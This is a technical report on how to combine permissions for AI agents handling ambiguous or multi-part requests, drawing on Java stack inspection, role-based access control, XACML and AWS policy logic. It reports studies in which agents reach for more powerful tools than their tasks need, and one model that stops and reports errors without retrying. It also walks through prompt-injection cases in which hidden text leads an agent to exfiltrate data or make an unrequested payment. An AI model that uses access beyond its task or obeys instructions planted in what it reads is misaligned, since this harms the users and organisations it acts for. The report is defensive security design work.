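For "Sort out the Henderson invoice", the intersection is read_billing. That is enough if the user wants an explanation, which has a probability of 0.5. A payment would lack one permission and a dispute would lack two, so the average shortfall is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7 permissions. The union covers all three readings, but the average number of unneeded permissions is

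0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.3

The rules compare differently on "Pay the agreed part and dispute the rest", because the user wants both tasks done:

| Request | Rule | Missing permissions | Unneeded permissions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort out the invoice | Intersection | 0.7 on average | 0 | Complete with probability 0.5 |
| Sort out the invoice | Union | 0 | 2.3 on average | Complete |
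| Pay part, dispute the rest | Intersection | 3 | 0 | Neither task complete |
| Pay part, dispute the rest | Union | 0 | 0 | Both tasks complete |

Both guarantees fail if the true task is not on the list. Suppose the classifier's only candidates are "pay the invoice now" and "schedule the payment for Friday", but the user wanted an explanation. Both candidates need make_payment, so even the intersection grants it, although the true task doesn't need it. If the list includes the true task with probability at least 1 − α, each guarantee fails with probability at most α.

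The guarantees also depend on the table correctly listing the permissions each candidate task needs. If one task's row includes a permission the task doesn't need, the union rule grants it, while the intersection rule discards it unless every other candidate's row includes it too. If a row omits a permission the task needs, the intersection rule withholds it, while the union rule grants it if any other candidate's row includes it.

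### What happens as the list grows

Adding a candidate never enlarges the intersection and never shrinks the union. If the classifier adds "ask Henderson to resend the invoice", which needs only send_external_email, no permission is common to all four candidates, so the intersection is empty and the agent can do nothing. If the classifier instead adds "remove Henderson as a supplier", which needs read_billing and delete_supplier, the intersection stays the same but the union gains a destructive permission.

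Neither rule uses the probabilities, so a candidate with a probability of 0.01 has the same effect as one with 0.5. The cut-off for counting a task as a candidate is therefore very important. A longer list is more likely to include the true task, but it pushes the intersection towards no permissions and the union towards all of them. A shorter list gives more useful grants but is more likely to omit the true task, in which case the guarantees can fail. For example, dropping the dispute from the Henderson list would leave a union of read_billing and make_payment, which under-grants in the 20% of cases where the user wants a dispute.

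### Limits and guesses

Security systems intersect permissions routinely, which can make the intersection rule seem better established than it is. Usually, however, they are combining limits that all apply at once. Suppose the finance assistant is acting for a junior accountant and knows that the task is to pay an invoice. The accountant's own rights, the ceiling for finance agents and the needs of the task all restrict what it may receive:

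grant = user's rights ∩ ceiling ∩ N(t)

This grant is the largest set that respects all three limits, because any set within all three must also lie within their intersection. If the accountant has no right to make payments, the assistant should not receive make_payment, even though it then cannot finish the task. A limit can be worth having even if it rarely changes the grant. For example, Noyan's ceiling matters mainly when the classifier fails badly.

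When a request is ambiguous, only one of the candidate readings is correct. Explaining the invoice does not need make_payment, but nobody has forbidden the payment. The intersection rule still withholds every permission that at least one reading does not need, and relies on the agent being able to do something useful with the rest. With the Henderson message it probably can, because reading the invoice is all that an explanation requires and is a sensible first step towards a payment or a dispute. It probably couldn't if the readings had no permissions in common, or if the shared permissions allowed only the first half of something that is hard to undo.

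### Stack inspection and execution history

The programming language Java long used intersection to limit what code could do. A Java program may combine code from several sources, some more trustworthy than others. Untrusted code might call a trusted library and get it to do something harmful, which is known as the confused deputy problem. Java's defence was stack inspection. The stack is the list of calls that have not yet finished. Abadi and Fournet (2003), in *Access Control based on Execution History*, explain that each piece of code has a fixed set of permissions, usually based on its origin. When code attempts a sensitive operation, its permissions are the intersection of the sets for everything on the stack. A trusted library called by an untrusted program can therefore do only what both may do, unless the library explicitly asserts its own permissions.

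Stack inspection misses code that has already finished. If A calls B and then C, B is no longer on the stack when C runs, although B's result may determine what C does. *Beyond Stack Inspection* (Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann, 2007) gives an example in which A may write to any file and B has no permissions. A calls B to get a file name, B returns "passwords.txt" and A opens that file for writing. The check succeeds because it examines only A and the system code.

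Abadi and Fournet proposed intersecting the permissions of all code that has run. The system stores the current rights and updates them whenever a piece of code c executes:

new rights = old rights ∩ permissions of c

After B runs, the current rights are empty and A can no longer write to the password file. Code can explicitly restore rights, but only up to its own fixed permissions. An AI agent that has read an outside document is like A after B returns, since the document can influence everything the agent does next.

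The history-based method can also refuse harmless programs. In another example from Pistoia and colleagues, a program calls an unprivileged component that only prints "The program has started", and then opens a file. The system refuses to open the file, although the component did not influence that operation. If the programmer swaps the two steps, the program works. The researchers therefore proposed checking the permissions only of code that influenced the operation. Intersecting limits is sound when the limits all apply, but including irrelevant ones blocks legitimate work.

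### Why prohibitions add up

Delegation between agents also requires combining limits. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, describes an agent's authority as a scope with four parts: permitted resources R, permitted types of action A, permitted classes of data D, and forbidden combinations of actions X. When one agent delegates to another, the system combines the scope passed down with the scope of the receiving agent's role:

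S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The formula intersects permissions but unites prohibitions, and both operations narrow the agent's authority. The agent may take an action only if both sides permit it, and may not combine actions if either side forbids the combination. Suppose the main finance agent may not combine payments with external email, and the disputes agent's role forbids combining contract edits with external email. The disputes agent must follow both prohibitions, although the first is redundant but harmless if it cannot make payments anyway. Adding more agents to the chain can never remove a prohibition or restore a permission.

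Implementers could go wrong by applying the same operation to both permissions and prohibitions. Intersecting the two lists of prohibitions would leave the disputes agent with none, because neither prohibition appears on both lists.

### Two safe grants can make an unsafe one

Suppose a company forbids any agent to hold both make_payment and send_external_email, so that no agent can negotiate a settlement with a supplier and pay it alone. Paying the Henderson invoice requires only make_payment, and disputing it requires only send_external_email. An agent given the union of the two tasks' permissions would violate the policy, even though each task's permissions comply with it.

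A set of permissions is safe if it contains no forbidden combination. Removing permissions from a safe set cannot create a forbidden combination, so the intersection is safe if even one candidate's set is safe. The union can be unsafe even if every candidate's set is safe. If the first task has *a* permissions that the second lacks, and the second has *b* that the first lacks, merging them creates *a* × *b* pairs that neither task had. Paying has one permission that disputing lacks, and disputing has two that paying lacks, so merging them creates two new pairs. One is make_payment with read_contract, and the other is the forbidden pair.

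This matters even for "Pay the agreed part and dispute the rest", where the task needs every permission in the union. Role-based systems have long used separation-of-duty rules, which can forbid a combination of permissions even when a task needs all of them. When that happens, the company has to make an exception, involve a person or split the work between agents.

Ordinary software has the same problem. *JEP 411* (2021), a proposal from Java's OpenJDK project, notes that some Java permissions allow a series of safe operations whose combined effect would require a more powerful permission if code requested it directly.

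Muruaga blocks forbidden combinations of actions while the agent works, as Noyan suggested but did not test. A gateway between the agent and its tools records which types of action the agent has taken in the session and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden pair. Muruaga proves that if every prohibited outcome requires at least one forbidden pair, no sequence of permitted actions can produce that outcome. The proof assumes that the gateway processes requests one at a time and that the list of forbidden pairs stays fixed during the session.

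This protection depends on the list being complete. Muruaga tested it on 544 simulated attacks that tried to steal data. None succeeded with the full list, but 39.9% succeeded after Muruaga removed a single pair. The list also cannot stop an attack that needs only one permitted action. In a separate set of 510 attacks meant to cause direct harm, 60.4% succeeded even with the full list.

The gateway also hinders legitimate work. In a separate test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent's task completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points, or 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve high-impact actions. Those figures cover all of Muruaga's checks, so they don't show how much of the drop came from forbidding combinations. For the two-part invoice request, the gateway would allow whichever half came first and block the other. The person starting the session can authorize a particular pair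 in advance, but the proof no longer covers that pair.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against the best-known forbidden combination for AI agents, which is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Language models cannot reliably distinguish their user's instructions from instructions in the text they read, so an attacker can hide commands in an email or a web page (prompt injection). An agent with all three properties can read these commands, collect the private data and send it out. Willison lists cases of this attack in more than a dozen products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot and Slack.

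This attack needs all three parts, so a system that checks only pairs would either miss the trifecta or have to ban useful pairs. Willison notes that vendors can fix their own products but cannot protect users who combine tools from several sources. Each tool may be acceptable alone, but the user creates a dangerous union by combining them.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this warning into a rule for developers. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties:

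- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task requires all three, the agent must have supervision from a person or some other reliable check. Meta's example is an email assistant that receives a spam message with instructions to forward the user's inbox to an attacker. The developer can stop this attack by letting the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, giving it no real private data, or having a person check each draft before it goes out.

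A multi-label request can easily break the rule. "Find out what other suppliers charge and compare it with our contracts" combines a web search, which has properties A and C, with private documents, which add B. A single task can also break it. An agent that only explains Henderson's invoice already has A and B, because an outsider wrote the invoice and billing records are private. Paying the invoice changes state and disputing it sends an external email, so each adds C. Of the three readings, only the explanation can go ahead without supervision. The intersection, read_billing, also complies with the rule here.

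Willison objected to the rule in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) because an agent that processes untrusted input and can change state can cause harm even without access to private data. For example, a hidden instruction could lead it to delete public files. Meta itself calls the rule a supplement to least privilege and says that it does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges.

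Combining permissions is also harder when an agent can give one up. Meta allows an agent to start with A and C, for instance by browsing the web, and then switch permanently to internal data with communication disabled. Parkinson and colleagues adopt the Rule of Two in their proposal for elastic least privilege, but they keep every property attached to the session until the system discards the agent's context, because the agent retains what it has read even after losing permission to read it. Their version would refuse Meta's switch, although an agent that can no longer communicate cannot send the data out. Like history-based access control in Java, it blocks some harmless work in exchange for a simpler and stricter check.

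### Do agents leave spare permissions unused?

The union rule's 2.3 unneeded permissions would matter less if agents used only what their tasks required. *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, the source of the 544-scenario test mentioned earlier, shows that many do not. Its scenarios are separate from Muruaga's 544 attacks. Each scenario gives an agent three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six can complete the task. The ordinary tools sometimes return temporary errors unrelated to permissions. The researchers counted how often an agent used a powerful tool while it still had an ordinary one left to try.

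The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, but below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Errors made agents more likely to choose powerful tools. GPT-5.2 chose one first in 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably lower the rate. It reduced one model's rate from 68.8% to 62.5% but raised another's from 50.4% to 60.7%.

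*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on eight models but made the first call to each ordinary tool fail. Two small Qwen models used a powerful tool in 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios when nothing failed. When the first calls failed, they switched to one too early in 56.6% and 63.4% of scenarios.

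The original measure also understates the problem because it doesn't count agents that use a powerful tool after trying each ordinary one once. Those agents had no need to escalate either, since the ordinary tools always worked on the second call. Kimi K2.5 broke the original rule in 18.0% of scenarios but used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3%.

The researchers then labelled each tool with its privilege level and told the models to prefer the least powerful option. Qwen3.5-397B's use of powerful tools fell from 77.2% to 39.3% of scenarios, and GPT-5.2's fell from 16.0% to 2.4%. But avoiding powerful tools did not always get the work done. Without labels or instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a powerful tool in only 7.9% of scenarios and completed just 19.9% of all scenarios. It usually failed because it reported the errors and stopped without retrying.

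This evidence bears only indirectly on the union rule. The tools were simulated, and these models are not the newest. The powerful tools were also alternative ways to do the same task, whereas the union's spare permissions belong to other tasks. An agent explaining an invoice ordinarily has little reason to pay it. But if the billing system is unavailable, the agent might look for the same information in the contract, using a permission it received only in case the user wanted to dispute the invoice. The differences between the models are also large enough that designers should not assume an agent will leave a spare permission unused, even when nobody is attacking the agent.

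### The cost of withholding permissions

The intersection rule removes this temptation, but it can leave work half-finished. Suppose a user writes "Take $500 out of savings", and the candidates are a transfer to another account, which needs withdraw and deposit, and a cash withdrawal, which needs withdraw and dispense_cash. The intersection is withdraw alone, so an agent that starts work could take the money out of savings and then be unable to put it anywhere. That is worse than doing nothing, even though the agent has no unneeded permission. To prevent this, the system would have to check that the agent can complete a useful step before letting it begin.

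Constant refusals also lead people to weaken the controls. OpenJDK explains that under the Security Manager, the Java feature that included these permission checks, a developer who wanted only to restrict which files a program could read also had to identify and grant every other permission the program used. Because stack inspection intersects the permissions of all callers, a program that used a library often needed the library's permissions as well as its own. Library developers could avoid this by asserting their own permissions, but the code was complicated, and the easiest solution was to grant the program every permission.

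Mullan and Buckley report in *JEP 486* that very few applications enabled Java's Security Manager, and most of those "blindly grant all permissions to their code". More than 1,200 methods in Java's own libraries had to raise their privileges to work under it. Even getting the current time could require reading a time-zone file that the program had no permission to open. Java 24 permanently disabled the feature (Oracle, *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled*).

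Intersection was only one reason for this failure. The checks were also slow, and the web applets they were designed to contain had disappeared. But developers found the result too restrictive even though Java was intersecting limits, which is sounder than intersecting guesses. Intersecting guesses should produce more refusals that users see as plainly wrong, because it withholds permissions that nobody has objected to.

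An administrator who receives enough complaints about the finance assistant may add make_payment to the table row for explaining invoices, and then to the row for disputing them. The intersection for the Henderson message would then include make_payment. The rule would still never over-grant by the table's definition of need, but an agent asked only to explain an invoice could pay it.

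## How do role-based systems and policy languages settle conflicts?

Role-based systems give a user the union of their roles' permissions and forbid certain combinations of roles. Policy languages let an administrator choose what happens when one policy permits an action and another denies it. Two standard choices are permit-overrides, which corresponds to the union rule, and deny-overrides, which corresponds to the intersection rule only if each task's policy explicitly denies whatever the task does not need. If the policies only list what they permit, deny-overrides also produces the union.

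### Users, roles and sessions

In role-based access control, an administrator attaches permissions to roles, such as payments clerk, and gives each user one or more roles. Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues (2001), in *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control*, set out the features that such systems share. According to NIST, the US standards agency, the proposal became an industry standard in 2004. Users work in sessions, in which they activate some of their roles and leave the rest inactive. If the active roles are r₁ to rₖ, and P(r) is the set of permissions attached to role r, the session's permissions are

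P(r₁) ∪ P(r₂) ∪ … ∪ P(rₖ)

The proposal requires every system to let users exercise several roles at once. Ferraiolo and colleagues conceded that this might be too strict for an organisation with only tens of roles, but thought it suited those with hundreds or thousands. Combining the roles' permissions by union involves no guesswork because the user holds every active role, so this case resembles a multi-label request more than an ambiguous one.

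Combining roles can be unsafe, just as combining tasks can, so these systems add separation-of-duty constraints. A static constraint forbids giving any user n or more roles from a given set. For example, a company may not want the same person to have both the role for requesting spending and the role for approving it. *An Efficient Framework for User Authorization Queries in RBAC Systems* (Wickramaarachchi, Qardaji and Li, 2009) defines a dynamic constraint as one that forbids a user to activate t or more roles from a set in a single session, even if the user holds all of them.

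Suppose the finance assistant's company has these roles:

| Role | Permissions |
|---|---|
| Viewer | read_billing |
| Payer | read_billing, make_payment |
| Disputes | read_billing, read_contract, send_external_email |
| Correspondence | read_contract, send_external_email |
| Supplier manager | read_billing, read_contract, delete_supplier |

The company still forbids any agent to hold both make_payment and send_external_email. To enforce this, an administrator adds a dynamic constraint that no session may activate both Payer and Disputes.

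### Why excluding roles limits permissions only indirectly

The constraint does not achieve its purpose. An agent can activate Payer and Correspondence, which are not mutually exclusive, and hold the forbidden pair.

*On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, describes the general form of this problem. Separation of duty is the objective that no one person, or no group below a certain size, can complete a sensitive task alone. Making roles mutually exclusive is a mechanism for reaching that objective, and whether it works depends on which permissions each role contains. If one role contains every permission the task needs, no exclusion between roles can help. Exclusions that work can also stop working when someone adds a permission to a role.

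Checking whether users' roles comply with a list of static exclusions is fast, but checking whether the exclusions achieve the intended separation is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. However, Li and colleagues note that software for solving logical formulas works well in practice. They also describe an earlier remedy by Kuhn, which bars every other role from containing a permission that belongs to either of two mutually exclusive roles. That would rule out the Correspondence role, but it would also stop Payer and Disputes from sharing read_billing. An agent system can avoid this difficulty by forbidding combinations of permissions rather than roles, as Noyan's rules do.

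Role hierarchies can create a similar gap. In many systems, a senior role inherits the permissions of a junior one. If an administrator bars users from activating two junior roles together but doesn't do the same for the senior roles that inherit from them, a user can activate both senior roles and receive the permissions the rule was meant to separate.

Dynamic constraints are also limited to one session, so an agent could email Henderson about a settlement in the morning and pay it in a new session in the afternoon. Li and colleagues give a similar example in which Bob orders goods, loses the permission to order and then gains the permission to authorize payments. Bob never holds both permissions at once but can still pay for the order. A system can prevent this by removing a user's unfinished orders before it revokes a permission used in them, or by recording who did what for each unfinished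 order. In this report, "dynamic separation of duty" means the session-based kind, but older work uses the same name for the history-based kind.

### Choosing roles that cover a task

A system that knows which permissions a task needs must still find roles that supply them. Researchers call this the user authorization query problem, which Zhang and Joshi introduced in 2008. In the more general version by Wickramaarachchi and colleagues, the system receives a required set of permissions and an allowed set, and it looks for a set of roles R such that

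required ⊆ P(R) ⊆ allowed

and R breaks no exclusion. It can also aim for as few permissions as possible, or as many.

When a request is ambiguous, the system can use the intersection of the candidate tasks' permissions as the required set and their union as the allowed set. Aiming for the fewest permissions then gets as close to the intersection as the roles permit, and aiming for the most gets as close to the union.

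For "Sort out the Henderson invoice", the required set is read_billing and the allowed set is all four permissions. *Towards Better Understanding of User Authorization Query Problem via Multi-variable Complexity Analysis* (Crampton, Gutin and Majumdar, 2021) gives two rules for shortening the list of roles. The first deletes any role that contains no required permission, which removes Correspondence. The second deletes any role that contains a permission outside the allowed set, which removes Supplier manager because it includes delete_supplier. Of the three roles left, Viewer grants only read_billing.

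If the company had no Viewer role, the smallest sufficient role would be Payer, which grants one extra permission, while Disputes grants two. The agent could then make payments when the user might only want an explanation. Counting permissions gives paying and reading a contract equal weight, so a system that minimises over-grants should weight each permission by its risk.

"Pay the agreed part and dispute the rest" requires all four permissions and allows no others. Wickramaarachchi and colleagues' search method starts with permissions that only one role can supply. Only Payer contains make_payment, so the search selects it, and the exclusion then rules out Disputes. Only Correspondence can now supply the other two permissions, so the search selects it too and reports success. This selection satisfies every constraint the administrator wrote, but it gives the agent the forbidden pair.

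A greedy method would start with the role that covers the most, choose Disputes and then Payer, and check the exclusions only afterwards. It would refuse this request, which happens to be what the company wants. In general, though, greedy methods refuse too much. Wickramaarachchi and colleagues tested Zhang and Joshi's greedy method on about 1,000 randomly generated cases. It chose roles that violated an exclusion in 94% of cases in one of its two modes and in 39% in the other. Some of those cases may have had no valid answer, and random roles are a poor guide to real companies. Even so, a thorough search clearly avoids many needless refusals, provided that the constraints match what the company intends.

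The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Trying every set of roles means checking 2ⁿ sets for n roles, or about a million for 20 roles. In the 2009 experiments, translating the problem into a logical formula and using a standard solver took a few seconds even for the larger cases. Crampton and colleagues proved that the problem remains hard without any exclusions. For that version, they also give a method whose running time grows with 2ᵏ, where k is the number of roles that contain a permission outside the required set. In the shortened Henderson list, only Payer and Disputes contain such a permission, so there are four combinations to check.

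Much of this difficulty comes from bundling permissions into roles. A system that grants permissions individually, as Noyan's does, can grant exactly the required set and then check it for forbidden combinations.

### XACML's decisions and combining algorithms

Roles only add permissions, but a policy can also deny them. In XACML, an access policy language published by the standards organisation OASIS, a policy contains rules that permit or deny actions under certain conditions and a target that specifies which requests it covers. Evaluating a policy produces one of four decisions: Permit, Deny, NotApplicable or Indeterminate. NotApplicable means that no policy applies to the request, and Indeterminate means that an error occurred during the evaluation, as Margheri, Masi and colleagues (2016) explain in *A Rigorous Framework for Specification, Analysis and Enforcement of Access Control Policies*.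 Their own policy language borrows these decisions from XACML.

When several policies cover one request, a combining algorithm turns their decisions into one. Mejri and Yahyaoui (2016), in *Formal Specification and Integration of Distributed Security Policies*, describe four:

- Deny-overrides returns Deny if any policy denies, and Permit if none denies and at least one permits.
- Permit-overrides returns Permit if any policy permits, and Deny if none permits and at least one denies.
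- First-applicable returns the decision of the first policy in the list that applies.
- Only-one-applicable returns the decision of the one policy that applies, or Indeterminate if more than one does.

The algorithms also treat errors differently. Suppose one policy permits an action, and an error interrupts another policy that could have denied it. In the formal account in *The Logic of XACML* (Ramli, Nielson and Nielson, 2011), deny-overrides then returns Indeterminate, while permit-overrides returns Permit.

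To use these algorithms on an ambiguous request, a system can treat each candidate task as a policy and ask about each permission separately. The results for the Henderson message depend heavily on whether a task's policy denies the permissions that the task does not need or just leaves them out. In this table, the policies run from the most likely task to the least likely:

| Algorithm | Each policy denies the rest | Each policy leaves out the rest |
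|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Grants read_billing | Grants all four |
| Permit-overrides | Grants all four | Grants all four |
| First-applicable | Grants read_billing | Grants all four |
| Only-one-applicable | Indeterminate for all four | Indeterminate for read_billing, grants the other three |

In the middle column, deny-overrides is the intersection rule and permit-overrides is the union rule. First-applicable follows a priority order and grants whatever the first task needs. The first task here is an explanation, so the result matches the intersection. If the payment came first, the agent would also get make_payment.

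Only-one-applicable is the closest of the four to escalation, since the system could refer every Indeterminate result to a person. But it would unnecessarily refer read_billing, the one permission that all three readings need. In the right-hand column, the algorithm withholds read_billing and grants the three permissions that are in dispute, which is the reverse of what it should do. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 4.0*, a draft from 2024, drops only-one-applicable but lets users define their own algorithms.

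One of the operators that Mejri and Yahyaoui define fits the escalation rule better. It permits an action if both policies permit it, denies it if both deny it, and otherwise leaves it undecided. If each task's policy denies every action it does not permit, the undecided actions are exactly those on which the policies disagree, and the system can refer them to a person.

### Why deny-overrides can grant the union

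Deny-overrides sounds like the cautious choice, so a developer might select it and assume that it grants only what the candidate tasks share. The formula that Mejri and Yahyaoui give for an operator that puts denials first shows why this can fail. If policy 1 permits the set A₁ and denies D₁, and policy 2 permits A₂ and denies D₂, the combination permits

(A₁ − D₂) ∪ (A₂ − D₁)

where the minus sign removes the second set from the first. If neither policy denies anything, D₁ and D₂ are empty and there is nothing to remove, so the result is

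A₁ ∪ A₂

If each policy instead denies everything it does not permit, removing D₂ from A₁ leaves only what both policies permit. Removing D₁ from A₂ leaves the same set, so the result is

A₁ ∩ A₂

Look-up tables like the one for the Henderson message are of the first kind, because they list what each task needs and leave out everything else. If a developer converts each row into a policy without adding denials and then chooses deny-overrides, the agent gets make_payment, read_contract and send_external_email, whichever task the user meant.

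The remedy is to add a default denial to each task's policy before combining the policies. The International Telecommunication Union's edition of XACML 3.0 (ITU, 2013) includes a standard algorithm for this, deny-unless-permit, which always returns Permit or Deny (Axiomatics, *Combining algorithm*). Applying it to the combined result would be too late, because deny-overrides would already have returned Permit for all four permissions. The default would then deny only permissions that no candidate needs, such as delete_supplier.

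The same policies then need a different algorithm for a multi-label request. With default denials in place, deny-overrides would reduce "Pay the agreed part and dispute the rest" to read_billing, while permit-overrides would grant all four permissions. But permit-overrides is dangerous if the policies also include real prohibitions. If the company had banned payments to Henderson during an audit, for example, the payment task's Permit would override the ban. A safer design combines the tasks' policies first, using permit-overrides, and then combines the result with the company's prohibitions using deny-overrides. The company's bans then always hold, but one task's default denial doesn't block a permission that another task needs.

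### Telling conflict apart from missing information

A deny-overrides rule returns Deny if any policy denies the action, so the result doesn't show whether all the policies denied it or only some did. This matters when a request is ambiguous, because asking the user what they meant can settle a disagreement between policies, but there is no reason to ask if no interpretation of the request needs the permission.

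Four-valued logic preserves this difference. Ordinary logic has two values, true and false. The logic of the philosopher Nuel Belnap adds "both", for conflicting information, and "neither", for no information. Bruns and Huth applied it to access policies. Crampton and Sellwood (2018), in *Relationships, Paths and Principal Matching*, use a notation that makes the four values easy to see. They collect the decisions of all applicable rules into a set, with 1 for permission and 0 for denial. If the Henderson policies include default denials, the sets are:

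| Permission | Set of decisions | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| read_billing | {1} | Grant it |
| make_payment | {0, 1} | Ask which task the user meant |
| delete_supplier | {0} | Withhold it |
| Any permission, if no known task matches | { } | Report that no policy covers the request |

The empty set identifies requests that match no known task, which a system could otherwise confuse with ordinary refusals. The user can resolve {0, 1} with a brief clarification, but an empty set may require someone to write a new policy.

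XACML's four decisions only partly match Belnap's four values. NotApplicable corresponds to "neither", but Indeterminate signals an error, and XACML usually resolves a conflict between policies to Permit or Deny, so the final decision doesn't show that they conflicted. Ramli and colleagues found that earlier attempts to describe XACML with Belnap's logic sometimes gave different results from the standard.

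Four-valued logic also cannot detect a disagreement that is not written into the policies. If the policies for explaining and disputing invoices both omit make_payment without denying it, the set for make_payment is {1}, the same as if every policy had approved it.

### How AWS combines policies

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, uses both union and intersection. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* describes two kinds of policy that grant permissions. Identity-based policies attach to a user or role, and resource-based policies attach to a resource, such as a file store. Within one account, AWS normally allows an action if either kind allows it. Other policies only set limits, which AWS intersects with the permissions granted. A permissions boundary caps what a user or role may do, and an organisation's control policies cap whole accounts.

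An explicit denial in any of these policies overrides every permission. AWS (2025) distinguishes this from an implicit denial, which occurs when no policy allows the action. The audit example required this distinction to separate permissions that the company forbids from those that a task does not need.

AWS also has session policies, which a program can supply when it requests temporary credentials. For a role within a single account, the usual result is

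allowed = ((I ∪ R) ∩ O ∩ B ∩ S) − D

where I and R are the permissions from identity-based and resource-based policies, O, B and S are the limits from the organisation, the boundary and the session policy, and D is the set of explicit denials. A limit that nobody has set drops out of the formula.

A session policy is well suited to task-based permissions. If the finance assistant's role allows all four permissions and the task is to explain the invoice, a session policy that lists only read_billing limits the session to that permission. If the request is ambiguous, however, the system has to decide which permissions to list before AWS evaluates anything. If a developer instead attached one identity-based policy for each candidate task, the assistant would get the union of their permissions, because AWS accepts a permission from any of them.

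Adding explicit denials to those policies would produce the intersection, but it would make them useless for multi-label requests. The payment policy would deny send_external_email, and no other policy could override that denial. It is simpler to calculate the intended grant first and write it into one session policy.

As an exception, if a resource-based policy grants a permission directly to a particular role session, implicit denials in the boundary and the session policy do not limit that permission. For example, if the contract store's policy grants read access to the assistant's session, the assistant can read contracts even though its session policy lists only read_billing. An explicit denial would still block access. If the resource-based policy names the role instead of the session, the implicit denials normally apply.

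### When the applicable policy is unknown

Ceilings, explicit denials and forbidden combinations apply to agents unchanged, because they hold whichever task the user meant. Combining algorithms carry over less well, because they assume that the system can tell which policies apply and that every applicable policy should count toward the decision. When a request is ambiguous, only one task's policy applies, and treating all the candidates as applicable gives the wrong readings the same authority as the right one.

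XACML offers a more accurate way to represent the situation, although its designers intended it for errors. Version 3.0 divides Indeterminate into three values, according to whether the policy could have returned only Permit, only Deny, or either. Suppose the system loads the policies for the three Henderson tasks, with default denials, but marks the task itself as unavailable, so that it cannot determine whether any policy's target matches. By the rules that Ramli and colleagues set out, each policy then returns Indeterminate along with the decision it could have made:

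| Permission | Explain | Pay | Dispute | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| read_billing | Permit | Permit | Permit | Only Permit possible |
| make_payment | Deny | Permit | Deny | Either possible |
| read_contract | Deny | Deny | Permit | Either possible |
| send_external_email | Deny | Deny | Permit | Either possible |
| delete_supplier | Deny | Deny | Deny | Only Deny possible |

Deny-overrides and permit-overrides give the same combined results here, so the developer no longer has to choose between them. Under the escalation rule, the system can grant read_billing, withhold delete_supplier and refer the other three permissions to a person.

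Developers would have to build this last step themselves. Deny-biased enforcement software refuses everything except a clear Permit, so it would withhold read_billing too. The developers' code would also have to distinguish real errors from uncertainty about the task, because a failed database query can produce the same Indeterminate values. In Margheri and colleagues' policy language, policies can trigger follow-up actions, such as sending a message, only after a Permit or a Deny, so an Indeterminate result could not trigger the question to the user.

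Even then, like the intersection and union rules, the result would be unreliable if the true task were missing from the list of candidates, and would not account for how likely each candidate is.

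## Can each subtask hold its own permissions instead of sharing a merged set?

When a request contains several tasks, a system can give each task to a separate agent that holds only the permissions for that task. For "Pay the agreed part and dispute the rest", one agent could make the payment and another could write to Henderson, so neither would need the combined permissions. This works only if the system also controls what the agents pass to each other. Separating the tasks does not help with ambiguous requests.

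### The compiler that overwrote the bills

The main danger of a merged grant is the confused deputy problem, which Java's stack inspection also addressed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates it with a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. Because the compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, the operating system let it write to any file there, including Tymshare's billing records. One user named the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it with debugging output.

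The user had no right to change the billing file, and the compiler had that right only so it could record statistics. According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler drew its authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and could not specify which one it was using. The operating system checked only whether the compiler had the right to write there, which it did.

An agent with a merged grant is in the same position. Suppose the finance assistant holds all four permissions for the two-part Henderson request, but needs make_payment only for the agreed part. While preparing the dispute, it reads a note in which Henderson demands the full balance today, and it pays the full balance. The assistant has used a permission the accountant granted for the agreed part to do what Henderson wanted, but the payment system would detect nothing wrong. Surapani and colleagues trace a similar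 failure across two agents. A user asks for a summary of some invoices, one message in the inbox asks for a payment, and the main agent passes the payment request to a finance agent without the read-only restriction on the original task.

### Naming a resource and authorizing its use together

A capability is an unforgeable token that names a resource and grants the right to use it. The idea comes from operating-system research in the 1960s. In an early design, each computation had a list of capabilities, and each capability pointed to one object and specified the permitted uses, such as reading or writing. A program referred to an object by the position of its capability in the list, so it could not refer to any object for which it had no capability.

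In Hardy's solution, the compiler holds a capability for the statistics file, and each user gives it another for the debugging file. A user who may not write to the billing file has no capability for that file to give. The compiler doesn't have to check file names or choose between its sources of authority, because each capability both identifies a file and grants access to it. Tymshare had first tried a command that let a program switch between two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

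This protection is weaker when a language model chooses which capability to use. Hardy's compiler was fixed code that always used the statistics capability for statistics. An agent makes the choice at each step, and the text it reads can influence that choice. *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) notes that capabilities solve the confused deputy problem for a single call, but that a program with many steps may hold several unrelated authorities at once. An agent that holds separate capabilities for paying and disputing can therefore still misuse one of them, much as it could with a merged grant. To prevent this, the system has to give the capabilities to different agents with separate contexts.

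### Passing on a weaker right

Splitting a job also requires a way to derive narrow rights from broad ones, called attenuation. Its basic rule is that the holder of a capability can derive a weaker one to pass on, but never a stronger one. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) bases its treatment of delegation on this rule and names macaroons as its closest precursor.

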